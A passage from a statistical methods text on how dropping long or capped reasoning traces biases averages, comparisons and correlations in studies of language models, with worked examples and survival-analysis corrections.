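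Dai and Fan then raised the cap from 8,192 to 32,768 tokens for 16 model configurations that had run out of tokens. Eight of them still ran out, on strings of only 40 to 100 items. Counting identical items is an extreme case because a model cannot tie a written subtotal to a place in the string, a problem that doesn't arise when checking a step in a mathematical proof.

Some results change little when the missing traces are included. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) raised a cap from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens, which reduced the share of unfinished responses from 9.6% to 3.2%. The set of questions that counted as hard changed no more than it did between two runs with the same cap. Cochran raised the chat model's cap from 600 to 1,280 tokens and repeated an analysis of how far the model's uncertainty about its answer falls over a trace. The correlation between that fall and correctness had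 been 0.41, and the new 95% interval was 0.42 to 0.57, so unfinished traces had not created the correlation. Both results concern what models write and may not hold for measurements of attention heads or circuits.

### Telling productive from unproductive traces

Length alone cannot distinguish a trace that is about to succeed from one that is making no progress, so Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi looked at how the model revises its work. They had Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, score each line of its own traces for how strongly the line reconsidered something earlier. They counted lines scoring above a threshold as backtracks and grouped backtracks that started within 500 words of each other into bursts.

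On the AIME 2024 problems, 93–96% of correct traces and almost all wrong ones contained at least one backtrack at moderate thresholds. Backtracking came earlier in correct traces, after about 2,000 words, compared with about 3,000 in wrong ones. Wrong traces averaged 4.8 bursts of two or more backtracks, and correct traces averaged 1.9.

Longer traces have more room for bursts of backtracking, so the researchers also compared traces at the same relative position. In the last twentieth of a wrong trace, 21–25% of lines were backtracks, compared with 4–5% in a correct one. Repeated backtracking near the end is therefore a sign that the answer may be wrong, though an early, isolated correction is compatible with success. But the comparison pools all 30 problems, so hard problems that produce both more errors and more backtracking may explain part of the difference. The labels also come from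 the model itself, and there are no human labels to check them against.

Unproductive traces can end before they reach a cap. In Lin and Chen's proof tasks, nearly all the attempts that ended before the cap failed. Even on the 21 tasks that could be proved in a single line, the median attempt was between 36,700 and 71,000 tokens long, depending on the model, and no model proved more than half of these tasks. A study that keeps every finished trace can therefore still include many unproductive ones.

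Long traces may also contain much of the signal that probes detect. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) gave probes either the first 50 tokens of each trace or the first 5% of it. The 5% rule gave probes more text only when a trace exceeded 1,000 tokens. Half of the mathematics traces had fewer than 800, so probes usually received less text under this rule, yet they scored higher with it (88.1 against 79.8). The study concludes that the useful signal is in the long traces.

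### Traces stuck in a loop

When the token cap is high, the few traces that don't finish can be mostly repetitive loops instead of long reasoning. Only 31 of Chen's 45,000 responses reached the cap of 65,536 tokens. In 25 of them, the last 4,096 tokens were an exact repetition of a passage of at most 2,048 tokens, and in four of those 25 the model was repeating a single token. A higher cap would most likely have produced more repetition.

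Loops can be common in some settings. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) tested whether models refuse harmful requests, and Qwen3-30B-A3B hit the cap in 22.9% of trials. Wang, Yu and Zhang traced this to runaway strings of accent marks, not to a shortage of tokens. *LatentMD* (2026), a study of formatting errors, excludes every response that reaches 7,168 tokens, which removed 12–13% of the responses from Gemini-2.5-Flash and none from GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini sometimes fell into loops, but it also wrote two to three times as much as the other models, so the excluded responses include both loops and ordinary long answers.

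Long traces thus fall into three kinds:

| Kind | How to recognise it | Effect of a higher cap |
|---|---|---|
| Productive | Reaches the right answer if it has enough tokens | More correct answers |
| Unproductive | Keeps reversing or rechecking its work, and ends with a wrong answer or none | Longer traces, few additional correct answers |
| Stuck in a loop | Repeats the same text exactly | More repetition |

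The boundaries between kinds of long trace are not sharp. In 140 of the 697 wrong traces that Dai and Fan classified, the model recounted the string in nearly identical passes until it ran out of tokens, which is almost a loop. Five of the long responses by Llama-3.3-70B, the chat model in Chen's experiment, looped and then stopped normally. Researchers can often recognise a loop in a capped trace from its text, but to find out whether a trace is productive, they usually have to let the model continue.

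### Whether loops belong in the target population

One argument for including loops is that they are part of the population if it consists of whatever a model generates on certain questions with certain settings. Leaving them out can also hide a behaviour of interest. In Wang and colleagues' trials with harmful requests, Qwen3-30B-A3B passed 44 percentage points less often when it hit the cap than when it did not. Dropping the capped trials would make its pass rate look about 10 points higher. Researchers who decide what counts as a loop only after seeing the results can also remove inconvenient traces.

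However, many quantities that mechanistic studies measure make little sense for a loop. A trace that never reaches an answer has no point at which the final answer became fixed. The cap sets its length, so doubling the cap roughly doubles its weight in a per-token average. In Chen's data, six capped responses made up 0.04% of Llama-3.3-70B's responses, but 4% of its tokens and 60% of the sum of its squared lengths. Attention maps also grow with the square of length, so a few loops could take up most of an analysis's resources while showing little except how the model repeats itself.

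A study of how often or why a model fails should include loops, but a study of how a model works towards an answer can exclude them if it identifies them by their repeated text, using a rule fixed in advance, and reports how many there were on each question. Length is a poor substitute for such a rule. On Chen's problems, dropping responses longer than 8,192 tokens would have removed Nemotron Nano's nine capped responses, eight of them loops, along with nearly 700 correct ones.

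## How the exclusion distorts averages, comparisons and correlations

Leaving out long traces changes an average only if they differ from the rest on the quantity a study measures. How well researchers can judge the change depends on what they still know about the missing traces. Biostatisticians have studied both problems for decades because patients drop out of trials and people skip survey questions. Most of their definitions also apply to reasoning traces.

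### What remains of a dropped trace

Suppose a model reaches a cap of 16,384 tokens while working on a competition problem. If the study records the question and that the trace hit the cap, the trace's length is right-censored. The researchers know that it exceeds 16,384 tokens, but not whether the model would have stopped at 17,000 or 60,000, or what it would have answered. The capped attempts in Lin and Chen's proof experiment are right-censored, because the study reports how many there were for each model.

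If the study instead deletes the long traces and publishes only the finished ones, without reporting how many it deleted, the dataset is truncated in the statistical sense. Readers have no record that the model ever began the missing traces. He and colleagues, for example, don't report how many inputs they skipped for being too long.

When a trace is excluded for lack of memory, only its internal measurement is missing. Its length and answer are still known, but if the study doesn't report them, readers are no better off than with a truncated dataset, which has no record of the excluded traces.

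### Three kinds of missingness

In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) asked when an analyst can ignore the process that caused data to be missing. His central condition, "missing at random", is that the probability of the gaps that actually occurred, given the observed data, is the same whatever the missing values are. Statisticians now distinguish three kinds of missingness on this basis. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* that Rubin's paper did not use the term for one of them, "missing completely at random".

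Data are **missing completely at random** if every trace has the same chance of being absent. This would happen if a disk failure destroyed a random tenth of the saved traces. An analysis of the complete cases is then still valid but somewhat less precise, according to teaching material from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine.

Data are **missing at random** if the chance that a trace is dropped depends only on things the researchers have recorded. Suppose they analyse every trace on grade-school problems but, to save compute, only a random quarter of those on AIME problems. AIME traces are then underrepresented, but the ones kept are representative of the ones dropped, and the researchers can correct the balance because they know which question each trace came from.

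Data are **missing not at random** if the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for everything recorded. Suppose a study measures what fraction of each trace comes after the model settles on its answer, and records only the question for traces that hit the cap. If attempts in which the model settles late also tend to run longer, the cap removes a larger share of them than of other attempts at the same question, so the kept attempts misrepresent the dropped ones even after accounting for the question.

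Whether measurements count as missing at random can therefore depend on what researchers record. For example, a trace might finish at 30,000 tokens and then exceed the GPU's memory. If researchers keep its length, and length alone determines what fits in memory, the recorded data fully explain why its attention measurements are missing, so they are formally missing at random. The same is true of a capped trace if researchers keep its text, because the text shows that the model had not finished. This helps little in practice because no analyzed trace is as long as the dropped ones. The data violate positivity, the condition that every kind of trace has some chance of entering the analysis, so any estimate for the long traces depends on an assumption about how the measurement behaves beyond the limit.

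### When a length cutoff is harmless

A cutoff does not affect a dataset if no trace reaches it. Under Rubin's definition, such data are missing at random whatever the exclusion rule, because the definition applies only to the gaps that occurred. Seaman and colleagues found that most later authors use a stricter version, which must hold for every set of gaps that could have occurred. The stricter version is useful here because a new run of the same model may produce traces that reach the cutoff.

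Researchers can also restrict their conclusion to traces below the cutoff. For example, they don't need data on longer traces to describe how Qwen3-8B handles traces of up to 5,000 tokens. This works for a fixed token limit, but less well for a cutoff that depends on the GPU's free memory.

The average over the kept traces is also correct for all traces if the quantity has the same mean above and below the length limit. This may be true for measurements of simple components, such as an attention head that always attends to the previous token. It is much less likely for quantities defined relative to the whole trace, such as the position at which an answer becomes fixed.

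Dropping long traces leaves per-question averages unbiased if every question keeps at least one attempt and the measured quantity has the same mean in long and short attempts at the same question. But Feng and colleagues found that most models were right less often in their longer attempts at the same question, so the second condition is doubtful for any quantity that varies with correctness.

### The bias of a mean

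Suppose a study drops a share $p$ of the traces in its target population. Let $\bar x_K$ be the mean of the kept traces, $\bar x_D$ the mean of the dropped ones and $\bar x$ the mean of all of them. The full mean is a weighted average of the other two:

$$\bar x = (1-p)\,\bar x_K + p\,\bar x_D$$

Subtracting it from the kept mean gives the bias:

$$\bar x_K - \bar x = p\,(\bar x_K - \bar x_D)$$

The bias in an average is the share of traces dropped times the difference between the average of the kept traces and the average of the dropped ones. It does not depend on the number of traces, so a study with 100 times as many has a narrower confidence interval around the same wrong value.

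The bias can be large under a low token cap. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B four times on each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, with a cap of 4,096 tokens. The cap stopped 106 of the 120 traces. With these traces scored by forced answering, overall accuracy was 17.5%. Their figures imply that 11 of the 106 capped traces gave the right answer, compared with 10 of the 14 that finished. A study that dropped the capped traces would therefore report an accuracy of about 71%, which is 54 percentage points too high. The formula gives the same error, as 0.883 × (71.4 − 10.4).

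The true value in this comparison is the model's accuracy at 4,096 tokens. Its accuracy with unlimited tokens could be much higher, because forcing an answer cuts off reasoning that might have succeeded.

### How weighting enlarges the bias

The formula also holds for per-token averages, but $p$ then has to be the share of tokens dropped. If dropped traces are on average $\lambda$ times as long as kept ones, that share is

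$$p_{\text{token}} = \frac{p\lambda}{1 - p + p\lambda}$$

In an invented example, a study keeps 90% of its traces and finds that 60% of their tokens are redundant, meaning they come after the model has settled on its answer. The 10% it drops are five times as long, and only 20% of their tokens are redundant. These dropped traces contain more than a third of all tokens.

| Average | Weight of a dropped trace relative to a kept one | Share of weight dropped | Result from kept traces | Result from all traces |
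|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per trace | 1 | 10% | 60% | 56% |
| Per token | 5 | 36% | 60% | 46% |
| Per pair of tokens | 25 | 74% | 60% | 31% |

Including the dropped traces lowers the per-trace mean only from 60% to 56%, so a reader who checked only that average would conclude that the exclusion hardly matters. But the per-token mean falls to 46%, so the claim that most tokens are redundant holds for the kept traces but not for the full set. The claim would fail for any dropped traces more than three times as long as the kept ones.

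The last row covers quantities averaged over pairs of tokens, such as the entries of an attention map, again with assumed values of 60% and 20%. Long traces then determine almost all of the full average, and their attention maps are the least likely to fit in memory.

The direction of the bias depends on what the long traces contain. If they are mostly the model rechecking an answer it has already found, 90% of their tokens might be redundant. The true per-token figure would then be 71%, and the figure from the kept traces would be too low. The evidence in the previous section suggests that both types of long trace are common, so researchers can't tell the direction without examining some of the dropped traces.

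Knowing that a study dropped 10% of its traces is therefore not enough to judge a per-token result. Readers also need to know the share of tokens it dropped. Researchers can calculate that share exactly after an out-of-memory exclusion, but they can calculate only a minimum after a token cap, because the capped traces would have been longer.

### Comparisons under a common cap

Using the same cap for every model looks fair, but it treats the models equally only if they lose similar traces in similar numbers. For two models A and B, the error in the measured difference is

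$$p_A(\bar x_{K,A} - \bar x_{D,A}) - p_B(\bar x_{K,B} - \bar x_{D,B})$$

The two biases cancel only when these products are equal. The shares can differ greatly between models. Lin and Chen's limit cut off 9.5% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's attempts and 35.5% of GLM-5.2's. Comparisons between question sets have the same problem. With the 4,096-token cap, Zhou and colleagues' 1.5B model left 41% of its traces unfinished on the three hardest levels of MATH500 and 88% on the AIME.

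Dropping a larger share of traces from one group than from another can hide a real difference between them or create a false one, as two invented cases show. Both cases use the percentage of each trace that is redundant, averaged across traces.

| Invented case | Model | Share dropped | All traces | Kept traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden difference | A | 5% | 58% | 60% |
| | B | 40% | 44% | 60% |
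| False difference | A | 10% | 40% | 42% |
| | B | 40% | 40% | 53% |

The exclusion can hide a real difference between models. Suppose that in both Model A and Model B, traces below the length cap are 60% redundant and traces above it are 20% redundant. Model B writes many more long traces, so its traces are less redundant overall, but once the long traces are dropped, the two models look equally redundant.

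Dropping long traces can create a false difference between two models that have the same redundancy on every question. Suppose half the questions are easy, with 60% redundancy, and half are hard, with 20%. Model B writes longer traces on the hard questions and loses 80% of them, while model A loses 20%. In the remaining traces, B appears to waste considerably more of its reasoning, but only because it has lost more of its hard questions.

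When one model failed to finish a logic puzzle, Wei and colleagues dropped that puzzle for every model. Doing the same in this example prevents the false difference, because both models are judged on the same questions. But the comparison then covers only questions that every model can finish. If models have several attempts at each question, the wordier model's remaining attempts may also be unusually short for that model.

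A cap can also distort comparisons within a single model, such as a search for internal differences between correct and wrong traces. In Chen's data for Nemotron Nano, a cap of 8,192 tokens would have cut off just under 5% of the correct responses and more than half of the wrong ones. The remaining wrong responses would mostly be short, so a component that seemed to distinguish wrong answers from correct ones might only be typical of quick mistakes.

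### Correlations that the cutoff creates

Exclusion can also change the relationship between two variables, even when neither is length. Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins (2004), in *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias*, argue that the many problems epidemiologists call selection bias have the same causal structure. In each case, researchers restrict their analysis by a common effect of two variables. One is the exposure under study or a cause of it, and the other is the outcome or a cause of it.

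In one example, a genetic variant and smoking both cause heart disease but are unrelated in the population. Among people with heart disease, those without the variant are more likely to smoke than those with it, because something else probably caused their illness. A study limited to heart patients would find a negative association between the variant and smoking, although neither affects the other.

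Trace length can play the same role as heart disease. Hard questions lead to long traces, and some internal mechanisms presumably do too, such as an attention head that helps trigger a recheck of earlier steps. If a study keeps only short traces, the ones it keeps on hard questions are more likely to be those in which the model did little rechecking.

In this invented example, a model writes 200 traces on easy questions and 200 on hard ones, and the head's activity in each trace is either weak or strong. The cutoff removes few traces with one cause of length, but 80% of those with both. Each cell gives the number of traces before and after the cutoff.

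| Question | Head activity | Share kept | If activity is unrelated to difficulty | If activity is more common on hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Weak | 100% | 100 → 100 | 120 → 120 |
| Easy | Strong | 90% | 100 → 90 | 80 → 72 |
| Hard | Weak | 90% | 100 → 90 | 80 → 72 |
| Hard | Strong | 20% | 100 → 20 | 120 → 24 |
| **Correlation** | | | 0 → −0.29 | +0.20 → −0.13 |

When strong activity is unrelated to difficulty, it appears in half of the easy traces and half of the hard ones. After the cutoff, it appears in 47% of the remaining easy traces but only 18% of the remaining hard ones. When strong activity is more common on hard questions (60% of hard traces and 40% of easy ones), the cutoff reverses the order, leaving it in 25% of hard traces and 38% of easy ones. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the head is less active on hard questions.

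An exact rule describes the change. The odds ratio divides the odds of strong activity on hard questions by the odds on easy ones. If $s$ is the share of traces kept in each group, then

$$\text{OR}_{\text{kept}} = \text{OR}_{\text{all}} \times \frac{s_{\text{hard, strong}}\; s_{\text{easy, weak}}}{s_{\text{hard, weak}}\; s_{\text{easy, strong}}}$$

In the example, the factor is $(0.2 \times 1)/(0.9 \times 0.9)$, or about 0.25, so a true odds ratio of 2.25 falls to 0.56. The factor is 1 if each cause of length reduces the share of traces kept by the same proportion whether or not the other cause is present, for example with shares of 100%, 50%, 50% and 25%. A length limit is unlikely to produce this pattern if it removes few moderately long traces and nearly all of the longest.

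The example assumes that the mechanism affects trace length. If it doesn't, and isn't associated with anything else that does, the cutoff removes equal shares of weak-activity and strong-activity traces on each kind of question, and the factor is again 1. Researchers can partly check this after an out-of-memory exclusion if they can measure the component in at least the early part of the dropped traces.

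### Why random assignment may not help

Experiments that intervene on a model can also have this problem, even when the researcher decides at random which runs to alter. Hernán and colleagues show that a randomised trial can suffer selection bias if patients leave after the treatment has begun. In their example, a drug against HIV causes side effects that make some patients drop out, and patients with weaker immune systems are also more likely to leave. Treated patients who stay despite the side effects therefore tend to have stronger immune systems, so the drug appears to prevent AIDS even if it has no effect on AIDS risk.

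Suppose an experiment suppresses an attention head in a randomly chosen half of a reasoning model's runs, then lets the model write the rest of each trace. The suppression makes traces longer but doesn't affect accuracy. If the cap on trace length then removes mainly the altered runs on hard questions, the remaining altered runs would be on easier questions, and suppressing the head would appear to improve accuracy.

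Hernán and colleagues note that volunteers' self-selection cannot produce this bias when researchers assign treatments only after people have agreed to take part. Bogdan and colleagues' attention suppression is similar to such a trial, because it alters the model's processing of a trace that is already complete. Any exclusion for length comes before the intervention and can't depend on its effect. The comparison between the normal and altered runs is therefore fair for the kept traces, but the effect may differ in longer ones.

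### A measured case: accuracy among unfinished traces

Two studies from 2026 measured how selection changes results about reasoning traces, and they show that the effect matters with real models. Neither studied traces dropped for lack of memory, and neither examined circuits or attention heads, so they don't show how large the error is in any particular mechanistic finding.

Zhou and colleagues examined the claim that models lose accuracy when they reason for too long. This claim often rests on a curve of accuracy against tokens used so far, averaged over the traces still running at each point. Traces that finish early are more likely to be correct, so as they drop out, the average covers a less successful group.

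The researchers generated one trace for each of 367 MATH500 problems with the 1.5B model and 262 with a 7B model from the same family, again with a cap of 4,096 tokens. Every 512 tokens they forced an answer from a copy of the trace, while the original continued undisturbed. Let $\tau$ be the length at which a trace ends, and let $A(T)$ be 1 if the answer forced after $T$ tokens is right and 0 if it is wrong. Accuracy among the traces still running is $M(T) = \mathrm{E}[A(T) \mid \tau \ge T]$. Between $T$ and a later point $T'$, it changes by

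$$M(T') - M(T) = \underbrace{\mathrm{E}[A(T') - A(T) \mid \tau \ge T']}_{\text{change within continuing traces}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{E}[A(T) \mid \tau \ge T'] - \mathrm{E}[A(T) \mid \tau \ge T]}_{\text{change in composition}}$$

The within-trace term compares the same traces at both points. It is the rate at which wrong answers become right, minus the rate at which right answers become wrong. The composition term compares the traces that will continue to $T'$ with all those running at $T$, with both groups measured at $T$. Suppose four traces are running and three have the right answer. If two of those three then finish, accuracy among the remaining traces falls from 75% to 50%, even though no answer has changed.

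For the 1.5B model, accuracy among unfinished traces fell from 56.7% at 2,048 tokens to 48.3% at 4,096, while the number of these traces fell from 270 to 151. For the 7B model, accuracy fell from 50.8% to 46.4%, and the number of traces fell from 197 to 97. The two terms are shown below in percentage points, with totals calculated from unrounded figures.

| Tokens | 1.5B: within traces | 1.5B: composition | 7B: within traces | 7B: composition |
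|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 to 2,560 | +3.6 | −8.5 | +7.2 | −6.2 |
| 2,560 to 3,072 | +2.1 | −3.9 | +2.7 | −3.2 |
| 3,072 to 3,584 | +3.5 | −2.9 | +8.0 | −5.8 |
| 3,584 to 4,096 | −0.7 | −1.6 | +2.1 | −9.3 |
| **Total** | **+8.5** | **−16.8** | **+20.0** | **−24.4** |

The overall changes of −8.3 and −4.4 points thus each combine a gain within the traces that continue with a larger loss from the change in which traces are included. The 95% intervals for the gains are 2.1 to 14.5 points and 12.6 to 27.9 points. The two overall changes do not describe one fixed group of traces, because the set of continuing traces is different for each.

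The researchers label this analysis post hoc because they specified it after seeing their main results. The formula is an identity, so the terms have to add up, but the choice of analysis could still have depended on the data. The researchers later committed to the same analysis in dated internal plans before running several more models and settings. In all eleven configurations they report, the within-trace term is positive and the composition term is negative. The result is less certain for longer traces. In a run capped at 16,384 tokens, the gain between 4,096 and 16,384 tokens was 7.9 points, with an interval from −4.4 to 21.8.

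These averages lose short traces as they finish, while a memory limit removes long ones. The last point of the 1.5B curve comes from the 151 traces that hit the cap. A study that dropped unfinished traces would have no data at that point and too few traces at earlier points.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how dropping these traces affects the relationship between length and accuracy. With all traces included, accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points per additional 512 tokens for the 1.5B model and by 8.6 for the 7B model. Among traces that ended on their own, it fell by only 2.4 and 1.1 points, and the interval for the 7B model includes zero. Leaving out about 40% of the traces removed 74% of the slope for the 1.5B model and 87% for the 7B model. Adjusting for the problems' official difficulty levels removed only 8% and 3% of the slope.

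Neither slope shows what would happen with complete traces. The steep one comes from counting every capped trace as exactly 4,096 tokens long and scoring it by a forced answer, while the shallow one comes from leaving these traces out. Some capped traces would have succeeded with more tokens. Raising the cap to 16,384 tokens reduced the share of capped traces from 44% to 11% and increased accuracy from 75.7% to 80.9%.

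### A measured case: keeping only correct answers

Researchers also select traces by outcome, commonly in tests of faithfulness, which measure whether a reasoning trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, reviewed the protocols of 18 papers and found several that restrict at least one analysis to correct answers. For example, Bogdan and colleagues use only correct traces to measure the importance of reasoning steps on MMLU questions, but balance correct and wrong traces in their main mathematics data.

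To measure the effect of such a filter, Pan and Pan gave models arithmetic problems made up of linked steps, then changed one intermediate value and presented the altered problem separately. A program calculated the new correct answer, and a model passed if it gave that answer. Because the program worked for every problem, they could score the altered version even when the model had failed the original. For GLM-5.3, the 1,000 problems divided as follows.

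| Original problem | Passed after the change | Failed after the change | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly (kept) | 299 | 216 | 58.1% |
| Answered wrongly (dropped) | 208 | 277 | 42.9% |
| **All** | **507** | **493** | **50.7%** |

A study limited to correct answers would report 58.1% instead of 50.7%, an error of 7.4 percentage points. The formula for the bias of a mean gives the same number, since 0.485 × (58.1 − 42.9) is 7.4. Pan and Pan write it in an equivalent form. With $A$ equal to 1 for a pass and $C$ equal to 1 for a correct original answer,

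$$\Delta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A, C)}{P(C = 1)}$$

This version shows that a filter does not bias a mean when the measured quantity is uncorrelated with whether a trace is kept. It also applies to memory limits if $C$ is 1 for traces that fit in memory and 0 for those that do not.

The gap was 6.0 points for deepseek-v4-flash, 2.4 for deepseek-v4-pro and 1.6 for glm-5.2. The last two gaps are not statistically significant, and these runs were smaller, with 100 to 300 problems each. All the evidence comes from arithmetic problems, so the gap may be quite different for ordinary questions.

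Difficulty explains only part of the gap. Pan and Pan grouped the problems by number of editable steps and split the covariance into between-group and within-group parts, as the previous section did for length and correctness. For GLM-5.3, differences between groups accounted for 43% of the gap and differences within groups for 57%. Giving more weight to the kept problems from underrepresented groups removed only 23–34% of the gap, depending on the method. A similar adjustment for difficulty could leave much of the bias from a length cutoff.

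Pan and Pan's causal model also allows for selection on a common effect, in this case a correct answer. A model may answer correctly because it follows its written reasoning or because it has a shortcut, so the two can become associated among correct answers. In a simulation with an extreme setting, this reversed the comparison between two models. The first followed its reasoning in 45% of cases and the second in 70%, but among correct answers the figures were 50% and 31%. Reversals became rare when reasoning without a shortcut led to correct answers even moderately often. The main experiments found no sign of shortcuts, though the test could have missed a model that used a correct hint without mentioning it.

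Keeping only correct answers also tends to remove long traces, even if all of them fit in memory, because longer traces are more often wrong. If a study also has a token cap, the two exclusions overlap, and the number of traces lost to the cap understates how much the remaining traces skew short.

Pan and Pan recommend scoring every trace whenever the test allows it. They could calculate the gap exactly because they had scores for the problems that a filter would remove. After an out-of-memory exclusion, researchers know $p$ but cannot calculate $\bar x_D$, because they have no internal measurements of the excluded traces.

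## Statistical models that use the dropped traces

A dropped trace usually leaves a partial record, such as its question and either its length or the cap it reached. Statisticians in medicine, insurance and economics have developed several methods for using such records. Some methods estimate how long traces run and how they end. Others are meant to correct the average of something measured only in the kept traces, such as an attention head's score, but they require stronger assumptions.

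### Trace length: the Kaplan–Meier estimator

The Kaplan–Meier estimator gives the share of traces that run longer than any chosen length. For each trace, it needs the length reached and whether the trace finished there or hit a cap. If $d_i$ traces finish at length $t_i$, and $n_i$ traces were still running just before it, the estimated share longer than $t$ is

$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

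A capped trace counts as still running until it reaches its cap, then leaves the calculation. In an invented example, three of ten traces hit their caps, one each at 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens.

| Length reached | How the trace ended | Still running just before | Estimated share longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Right answer | 10 | 90% |
| 2,000 | Right answer | 9 | 80% |
| 3,000 | Right answer | 8 | 70% |
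| 4,000 | Capped | 7 | 70% |
| 5,000 | Wrong answer | 6 | 58% |
| 6,000 | Right answer | 5 | 47% |
| 8,000 | Capped | 4 | 47% |
| 10,000 | Wrong answer | 3 | 31% |
| 12,000 | Wrong answer | 2 | 16% |
| 16,000 | Capped | 1 | 16% |

An estimated 47% of traces run past 8,000 tokens. Dropping the capped traces would lower the estimate to 29%, and counting them as finished at their caps would lower it to 30%.

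The longest trace hit its cap, so the curve never reaches zero and the full mean length is unknown. Researchers can instead report a restricted mean, which counts only the part of each trace up to a chosen limit and equals the area under the curve up to that limit. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, the restricted mean is about 7,800, compared with 5,600 if researchers leave out the capped traces and 6,700 if they count them as finished. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a restricted mean for the number of steps AI agents take before making a claim, in episodes of at most 20 steps.

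Nagpal (2025), in *Estimation of Language Model Generation Length*, tested the Kaplan–Meier estimator on chatbot conversations. The prompt and the reply shared a window of 512 tokens, so a longer prompt left less room for the reply. In the full data, 49.1% of replies had at most 256 tokens. On the test conversations, dropping the unfinished replies gave an estimate of 65.3%, counting them as finished gave 59.8%, and the Kaplan–Meier estimator gave 46.6%.

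The key assumption is that a trace's cap is unrelated to the length it would have reached. A study breaks this assumption if it gives AIME problems a higher cap than grade-school problems, because AIME traces are also longer. *A Naive Bayes machine learning approach to risk prediction* (Wolfson, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2014) describes a remedy from medical statistics. If the assumption holds within each of several known groups, researchers can estimate a curve for each group and average the curves. Here the groups would be the question sets.

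The estimator helps least in the most common design, where every trace has the same cap. The formula then reduces to the share of traces still running at each length, and the curve stops at the cap. The estimator is also unnecessary when traces had finished before being dropped for lack of memory, because their lengths are known.

### Length and correctness together: competing risks

A trace can end with a right answer or a wrong one, but not both. Running the Kaplan–Meier calculation once for each kind of answer, and treating traces that end with the other kind as capped, can give chances that add up to more than 100%. In the example above, it gives a 44% chance of a right answer by 16,000 tokens and a 72% chance of a wrong one, a total of 116%. This happens because the calculation treats a trace that has already given a wrong answer as if it could still give a right one.

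Competing-risks models avoid this by giving each ending its own hazard, which is the rate at which traces still running at length $t$ end in that way. Let $h_1$ be the hazard of a right answer and $h_2$ the hazard of a wrong one. The share still running, $S$, and the share that have ended in way $k$, $F_k$, are

$$S(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t [h_1(u) + h_2(u)]\,du\right) \qquad F_k(t) = \int_0^t S(u)\,h_k(u)\,du$$

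At every length, $F_1$, $F_2$ and $S$ sum to 1. For the ten traces, the corresponding calculation gives about 42% right, 43% wrong and 16% unfinished at 16,000 tokens. Of the finished traces alone, 57% are right.

Jiang, Fang and Yu built a model of this kind, called CRATER, in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*. They fitted it by maximum likelihood, which chooses the hazards that make the observed data most probable. A response that finishes at length $T_i$ with ending $k_i$ contributes its hazard times the chance of having run that long. A response that reaches the cap $C$ contributes only the chance of running that long:

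$$L = \prod_{\text{finished}} h_{k_i}(T_i)\,S(T_i) \times \prod_{\text{capped}} S(C)$$

Each hazard depends on the question and on the model that answers it. CRATER represents a question by ten numbers, which the researchers derived from a text-embedding model and from the subject and difficulty labels of the training questions. For question features $v$, model $m$ and length $s$ as a fraction of the cap, the hazard is

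$$h_k(s \mid v, m) = \exp\{v^\top\beta_k + \log s + \alpha_{km}(s)\}$$

The term $\alpha_{km}$ is a line that can change slope at 18 points, so each model can have its own pattern of early and late endings. A penalty discourages unnecessary slope changes.

The data consist of 278,700 responses to 2,787 competition mathematics problems. Ten models answered every problem ten times, with a cap of 4,096 tokens per response, and 3.42% of the responses hit the cap. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning mode, and each model's average response on the evaluation problems was between 530 and 1,230 tokens long. The results therefore come from texts much shorter than most reasoning traces.

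In all ten models, the hazard of a right answer rose early and then fell. The models differed more in how they failed. In 13,870 attempts each on the evaluation problems, Qwen2.5-14B gave 3,041 wrong answers and hit the cap 23 times, while Qwen3.5-9B gave 285 wrong answers and hit the cap 1,350 times. Dropping capped responses would therefore overstate Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy. Among finished responses, it was 97.7% accurate, about the same as Gemma4-31B, the best model in the study, at 97.6%. Among all attempts, Qwen3.5-9B answered only 88.2% correctly within the cap, compared with 97.3% for Gemma4-31B.

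CRATER's predictions on new questions were only moderately better than those of simpler versions. The mean squared error, averaged over all token limits up to the cap, was 0.0910 for the full model, 0.0973 without the question features, 0.0939 with hazards held constant over the response, and 0.0996 with both simplifications.

The study also used the predictions to choose a model and a token limit for each question. At assumed prices, the best version cost 53% less than always using Gemma4-31B with the full token limit, and accuracy fell from 97.3% to 96.4%. When prices did not depend on model size, the saving was only 6% to 12%, and accuracy fell by more than the study's own limit.

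In a second application, the researchers predicted the chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed within 512 tokens. Treating the attempts as independent gave 90%, but the observed figure was 51%. Some questions are consistently harder for a model than their features suggest, so if one attempt fails, the others are likely to fail too. Adjusting for this variation brought the prediction to 52%. Any correction for dropped traces that relies on a question's recorded features instead of on the question itself would miss the same variation.

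CRATER describes responses only up to the cap and doesn't predict how the capped ones would have ended with more tokens. At the cap, it predicted somewhat too many unfinished responses and too few wrong ones.

Both methods can estimate the share of traces that a limit removes, but neither can recover an internal quantity that nobody measured. A model of length and correctness contains no information about the attention heads or circuits that produced the removed traces.

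### Weighting the kept traces

Inverse-probability weighting corrects an average by counting some kept traces more than once, so that they also represent similar traces that the study dropped. Let $x_i$ be the internal measurement for trace $i$, let $R_i$ be 1 if the study kept the trace and 0 if it did not, and let $\pi(X_i)$ be the probability of keeping a trace with recorded features $X_i$. For $N$ traces in total, the weighted average is

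$$\bar x_{\text{IPW}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{R_i\,x_i}{\pi(X_i)}$$

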